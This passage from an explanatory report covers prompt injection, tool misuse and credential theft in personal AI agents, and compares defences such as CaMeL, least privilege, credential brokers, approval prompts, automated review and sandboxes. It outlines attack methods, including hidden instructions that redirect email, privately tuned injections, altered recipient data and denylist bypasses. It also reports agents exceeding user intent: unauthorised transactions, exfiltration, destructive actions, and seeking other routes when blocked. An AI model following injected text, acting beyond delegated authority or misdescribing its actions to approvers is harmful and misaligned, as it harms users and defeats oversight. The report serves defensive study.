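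OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks selected from two rounds of this competition. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra runs Dots, OpenAI's personal agent, so the result is directly relevant to a product people use, although Dots adds its own tools and permissions to the model.

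The success rate for a single attempt was far lower in OpenAI's internal tests, where indirect injections succeeded against Astra 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for Sol. These attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra. Astra may therefore be better prepared for them than for an unfamiliar attacker's methods, which makes Gray Swan's test a useful check.

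The same two models can look safe or unsafe depending on the test:

| Test | Attempts allowed | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections from GPT-Red | One | About 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect injections from GPT-Red | One | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Selected attacks from Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| A simulated message board with improper instructions | One | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI repeatedly revised the message board test to provoke bad behaviour. Sol failed more often in the Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned than against GPT-Red's indirect injections. Percentages from such tests measure how often an agent fails once an attack has reached it, and most emails contain no attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

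Success rates also depend on how the agent operates. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, as a browser agent does, and used extended reasoning, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

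Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September 2026, says the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reports. It also says the model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

A very low success rate can also mean that the attacker was weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) notes that fixed attack templates are easy to filter. Two earlier methods trained one model to attack another by rewarding it for successes, but the attackers never succeeded against frontier models, so they received no rewards to learn from. Their failure is poor evidence that a more capable attacker would also fail. OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests because recent models almost always passed them.

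The security company PromptArmor instead looks for attacks that work. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one confirmed success is enough to show that a model is not immune.

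### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 0.21% that OpenAI reports for Astra, the chance is about 19%, and an attacker would need around 330 attempts to reach 50%. A mail provider might block the sender long before then.

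The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever the results of earlier attempts. Real attempts can break this assumption, making the true figure lower or higher.

The chance of success over repeated attempts will be lower if some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks work 2% of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the rest. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of tasks, compared with 63% if attacks worked 1% of the time on every task. The Claude Opus 4.6 results show this effect. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 95% of the time, and almost always within 200. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than others.

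The figure will be higher than the formula predicts if the attacker can see how the agent responded and uses that to improve the next message. An attacker can also install the same agent, test hundreds of messages on it privately, and send only the one that works. That message is much more likely to succeed than the average attempt in a test.

Different people's agents may share a model, so they may react to an attack in the same way. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 100 users, each of whose agents has a 1% chance of following it. If the agents react independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one follows it. If they all react identically, there is a 99% chance that none does and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but in the second case the harm comes in rare, large incidents.

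Real agents are probably somewhere in between, since their memories, tools and settings differ. In the public competition, some general strategies worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several families of models. However, the organisers collected 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models, so an attack that works on one system may not work on another.

### Tests without planted instructions

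Agents also misuse tools when nobody is attacking them, so tests with a very low attack success rate can still miss a common source of harm. OpenAI tested for this kind of misuse in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project management software. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

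| Unwanted outcome, without a confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% |

In normal use, the model also receives a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. With that policy, the overall rate was 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so users should see such outcomes less often. Still, Astra's 3.0% is more than ten times its failure rate against a single indirect injection in OpenAI's tests. The results show that an agent's safety depends on more than resisting hostile text, but because the two rates come from different tasks, they don't show that accidents are the greater danger.

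### What researchers have tested less

Baek and colleagues examined how far experiments cover the threats in their taxonomy. They selected 22 studies in which researchers attacked an agent and published material such as code, attack texts or test data. Sixteen studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven of the 22 also evaluated a defence. Baek and colleagues also looked at 11 benchmarks, ten of which cover single agents. Most of the benchmarks come from the same studies, so the two sets are not independent evidence.

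The experiments mostly cover prompt injection, jailbreaking, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Fewer cover compromises that persist across sessions or failures of human oversight. Both matter a great deal for personal agents, which keep memories for months and often rely on their owner to approve risky actions.

Credential theft is also thinly covered. The taxonomy's entries for token theft and account takeover rely on one cited source, and none of the 11 benchmarks focuses mainly on credential theft. Several measure data exfiltration, which could include a password or key. But a test that ends when the data leaves the agent cannot show whether a stolen token still works an hour later, what it gives access to, or how soon the owner notices.

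Baek and colleagues stress that these gaps apply to the studies they selected, not to the whole field. They excluded studies without public material. Their list of 22 also omits the OpenClaw experiments described above and MemoryDojo, which tested memory poisoning across sessions. The list is therefore better evidence of where research has concentrated than of what nobody has tested.

Even a well-designed test may not predict what happens on a particular person's computer. The same model and request can lead to different actions when the memory, tool results or permissions change, so Baek and colleagues ask researchers to record all of these along with the software versions. A personal agent that resisted every attack when new might behave differently after six months of saved notes and a dozen installed skills.

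## Measures that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. Someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to send a copy to an outside address. The copy gets sent only if the model follows the instruction, the agent calls the mail tool, the mail credential permits the call, and nobody stops the message before it goes out. Developers have measures against each step, but each measure has gaps.

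### Training and detectors

Developers can train a model on examples in which tool results contain hostile instructions, so that it learns to ignore them and follow the user. The training adds little or no delay when the agent runs, but it only makes failure less likely, and an agent's owner usually has to rely on the model's developer to do it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that training, filters and labels on untrusted text generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

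A detector is a separate program that examines text before it reaches the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that scans files, web pages and other tool results. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector adds a warning to the context and leaves the text in place. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still gets the text. But if the warning fails, hostile text can still influence the model.

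Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini for their February 2026 review of prompt injection. None was both trustworthy (secure, with decisions that people can explain) and useful while adding little delay. Simple methods, such as rewording outside text or marking where it begins and ends, added almost no time but gave little protection. Task Shield, which uses another model to check each action against the user's task, made the agent take about three times as long. Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls, was the best at stopping attacks that switch the agent to a different tool, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks. The agent ran faster with Progent than without protection only because it refused many tasks early. GPT-4o-mini was already an old model, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

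Some guardrails check what caused an action instead of how text is worded. Ahad and colleagues used matched cases to show that these guardrails can mistake legitimate tool use for an attack. In August 2026, they also reported that one monitor reduced attack success from 16% to 0% but lowered utility from 60% to 28%. Another guardrail, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matching unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a live test with conflicting outside text, it reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%.

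Defences often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences and found that fixed tests often significantly overestimate their protection.

Detectors for hostile text and training against injection guard against tool misuse and credential theft only when injected text causes them, so neither would have protected Summer Yue's mail.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

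CaMeL, a design published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is a conventional program that runs code. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the design, it would handle the meeting notes like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside text. It writes a short program that finds the notes, summarises them and sends the summary to Julie.
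2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the file tool. It stores the notes where the planning model cannot read them.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to a second model, which writes the summary. This quarantined model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records that the summary came from the notes and keeps track of any restrictions on who may read them.
5. Before calling the mail tool, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy, such as a rule that private notes may go only to people with permission to read them.
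6. If the call complies with the policy, the interpreter sends the summary to Julie.

The hidden text reaches only the quarantined model. It can corrupt the summary, but it cannot make the agent send a second email, because the planning model wrote the program without access to the notes.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. They ran 949 attacked cases for each model, with CaMeL protecting every agent individually.

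| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that still worked all exploited messages between agents. One agent copied untrusted text into a request to another, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

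On a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL's reduction was 13.4 points. The attacks in the test had rarely or never worked on those two models even without CaMeL, so the measured benefit was small compared with the drop in completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn, however, that GPT-5.5's 0% attack success rate may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones.

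Some tasks are lost because the planning model has to write its program before it receives any data, so the format of each tool's results must be known in advance. The model also cannot plan for a request such as "do whatever Sam's email asks", because the email determines the action. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences in their review could not support tasks of this kind. According to Ma and colleagues, attacks are much more likely to succeed on such requests, so users who turn off the protection to complete them lose it when they need it most.

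CaMeL's fixed plan also still allows attacks that change data instead of adding instructions. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, and an attacker has altered the chair's address in the notes. The unchanged program then sends the summary to the attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL's policies can block.

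*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using altered data succeeded in 49.1% of cases without a defence and 25.0% with the two-model design alone. Ordinary tracking of where data came from, combined with policies, reduced the rate only to 23.1%. Strict tracking, which also follows indirect influence such as untrusted data determining which step runs next, reduced it to 0%. But strict tracking depends on precise policies, and a complete set is much harder to write for real use than for a benchmark.

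### Least privilege and separate identities

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. If the agent could email only colleagues, it could not send the notes to the outside address even if the model tried. The limit applies whatever caused the action, so it also protects against mistakes. However, someone has to set the permissions, and the agent cannot handle a task that unexpectedly requires more.

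Permissions should also end when the task does. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a time-limited token for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. A short lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token, but it does not reduce the damage an agent can do while the token is valid.

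Dantuluri and Sundi combined several of these limits in an authorisation service. When one agent delegates work to another, the service issues a short-lived token that covers only the delegated work and is tied to the receiving agent's identity. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average. With a broad token it could perform all 8,100, so the size of the reduction depends on how many actions the simulation contained. A stolen token was useless unless the thief could also impersonate the agent.

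Giving the agent its own identity, separate from the user's, lets a service apply stricter rules to the agent and record whether the user or the agent acted. The user can also cut off the agent without changing their own login. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent is authorized to take. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checking each tool call, as it happens, against what the user delegated. They found few documented deployments that reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let that person contest it afterwards.

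### Limits on combinations and the Rule of Two

Because permitted actions can combine to cause harm, Muruaga includes prohibited combinations in an agent's scope. A scope has four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D) and prohibited combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the limits on the second agent's role:

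**(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

The second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it is bound by every prohibition in either one. If a scope prohibits combining "read a private document" with "send external mail", an agent that has read private meeting notes cannot email an outsider for the rest of the session.

Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model and tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo's four environments, data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%. A further check compared each action with the declared task and reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Utility was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 lower in another. The protection covers only combinations that someone has listed, and it can block legitimate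 requests, such as sending a list of prescriptions to a new dentist.

Meta's Rule of Two applies at the design stage and allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Meta shows how three hypothetical agents could comply.

| Agent | Property it limits | How |
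|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Changing things or communicating | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | Sensitive access | Its browser runs without the user's logins, and the agent has little private information |
| Internal coding agent | Untrusted input | A filter selects material by its author |

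An agent may also move from one permitted pair to another. For example, it could research a topic on the open web without access to private data, then lose external communication before opening internal systems. Meta says the rule is necessary until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, but warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or replace least privilege.

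### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a program that stores a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare that runs the broker in a separate container beside the agent. The agent sends the broker a request without a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the response. The model never sees the key, so it cannot reveal the key. The broker can also limit how often the agent makes requests, how much data it sends and which destinations it contacts.

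In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a stricter version in which the agent receives permission only for narrowly defined actions and cannot pass that permission on. They describe a prototype and a plan for evaluating it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault. An agent using this product completed an authenticated call without ever holding a reusable credential, and unrelated destinations received no credentials. The test used the researchers' own account and read-only requests to outside services, so it shows only that one configuration worked.

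A broker prevents the theft of the credentials it holds, but not their abuse. Suppose it holds the user's mail token, and the hidden text in the meeting notes instructs the agent to send the attacker both the token and a copy of the notes. The agent cannot send the token because it has no copy, but it can ask the broker to email the notes to the attacker. The request comes from the user's agent and goes to the usual mail service, so the broker adds the token and the email is sent.

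The broker still reduces the harm, because the attacker loses access once they can no longer influence the agent. The owner could also configure the broker to send mail only to people in the address book, which would block this attack but also stop the agent from writing to a new dentist. *API Secrets* lists least privilege, authorisation of individual actions and human approval among the safeguards that are still needed.

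A broker protects only the secrets it stores. If an old email contains a password, the mail tool can still put that password into the model's context.

### User confirmation

The runtime can ask the user to approve risky actions before the agent takes them. This could prevent harm from any of the three threats, and from mistakes, if the user notices the problem. But repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

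In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported using "Always Allow" just to dismiss permission prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both problems.

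Users may pay more attention when an agent asks them to make fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks users to approve a plan and later the finished code. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have rejected some of the plans because they were unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the figures do not prove that people are better at spotting risks in plans than in individual requests.

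Even careful users may not know what they are approving. Many approval prompts show a command but not its effect, and a routine-looking command can run a script that does almost anything. In other products, the agent writes the description of the action. Weng (2026) warns in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a compromised agent can describe a harmless action while a different one runs.

An accurate approval prompt can still leave out how earlier steps affect the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an agent that builds an attachment from raw data the user had restricted. Sending the attachment looks harmless unless the prompt shows where its contents came from. The proposed solution is to show the user the combined effect of the steps and compare it with the original restriction.

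Another approach is to have trusted software, rather than the agent, show the action to the approver. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this with a simulated approver that relied on the agent's explanation whenever one was available. The trusted display gave no protection until the researchers removed or hid the explanation.

*Options, Not Clicks* also tested a system called ConLeash, which applies "Always Allow" only within a defined boundary rather than to every use of a tool. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash to the ordinary prompts. The study was small, but it suggests that people may accept narrower permissions if granting them is easy.

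### Automated review

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that they largely lacked the permission systems researchers have proposed, which are strictly enforced and require little effort from users. Often the only alternative to asking the user was review by another model, and users had little or no control over that review.

Claude Code's auto mode uses this kind of review. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a web page therefore cannot reach it directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast filter clears most actions, and the model examines the rest more carefully.

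In an early evaluation, Anthropic found that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% (only about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

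Anthropic has since changed the system in response to attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and its miss rate on those tests fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

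A blocked agent may look for another way to complete the task. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections an agent can use, whatever the model outputs. It can block access to credential files and confine a malicious skill. According to Rashidi, IsolateGPT, a system that separates apps from one another, increased the running time of most tested queries by less than 30%. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability must be configured and network access weakens the isolation.

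Network access is a particular problem for personal agents because the user's mail and bank accounts are outside the sandbox. A sandboxed agent with permission to use the mail service can still send the user's meeting notes to a stranger. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a system that addresses this for browser agents by controlling the requests they send to websites, since any change to an online account requires such a request.

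Some tools try to restrict agents with a denylist of forbidden commands. Researchers tested 1,709 published denylists and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. The agent software can also have flaws. One in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed, could leak API keys before the user had decided whether to trust a project. Participants in the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

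Some sandboxes save copies of files so that the owner can undo an agent's changes to them. This would help after an accidental deletion, but it cannot recall an email the agent has sent.

### Vetting skills

A marketplace or an owner can examine a skill before anyone installs it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) recommends registering the abilities a skill adds, isolating the skill and applying the agent's permission rules to it, because a skill can lead the agent to do more than the user expected. Rashidi describes AgentBound, a similar approach for MCP servers that works out a server's permissions from its source code.

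There is little research on how well vetting works. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review deals mainly with the security of skill and plugin packages. Snyk's scan of ClawHub suggests that automated checks leave a lot of manual work, since staff confirmed far fewer malicious payloads than the number of skills the scanner flagged. An approved skill can change later, as the tool description did in the WhatsApp demonstration, so each new version needs another check.

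### Protection against each threat

The table compares the measures' effects on the three threats.

| Measure | Prompt injection | Tool misuse | Credential theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and input detectors | Make success less likely | Help when injected text is the cause | Help when injected text is the cause |
| CaMeL | Stops injected text from adding actions to the plan | Blocks unplanned calls, but altered data requires strict policies | Can stop the agent from sending secrets out, but not malware from copying them |
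| Least privilege | Does not stop the model from following hostile text | Reduces what the agent can do | Reduces what a stolen credential can open |
| Short-lived or identity-bound tokens | No effect | Little effect while the token is valid | Limit or prevent use of a stolen token |
| Separate agent identity | No effect | Allows stricter rules and clearer records | Lets the owner revoke the agent's access separately |
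| Rule of Two | Limits the most serious consequences | Limits misuse caused by injection, but not mistakes | Makes it harder for the agent to reach secrets or send them out |
| Credential broker | No effect | Little effect unless it also restricts requests | Protects the credentials it stores |
| User confirmation | Can stop the resulting action | Works if the user notices the problem | Works only if the theft requires an approved action |
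| Automated review | Can stop the resulting action | Blocks many harmful calls but misses some | Can block attempts to find or send out secrets |
| Sandbox | Does not stop the model from following hostile text | Protects local files better than online accounts | Can keep credential files out of reach |
| Skill vetting | Can find hostile instructions in skills | Can find misleading or malicious tools | Can find code that steals credentials |
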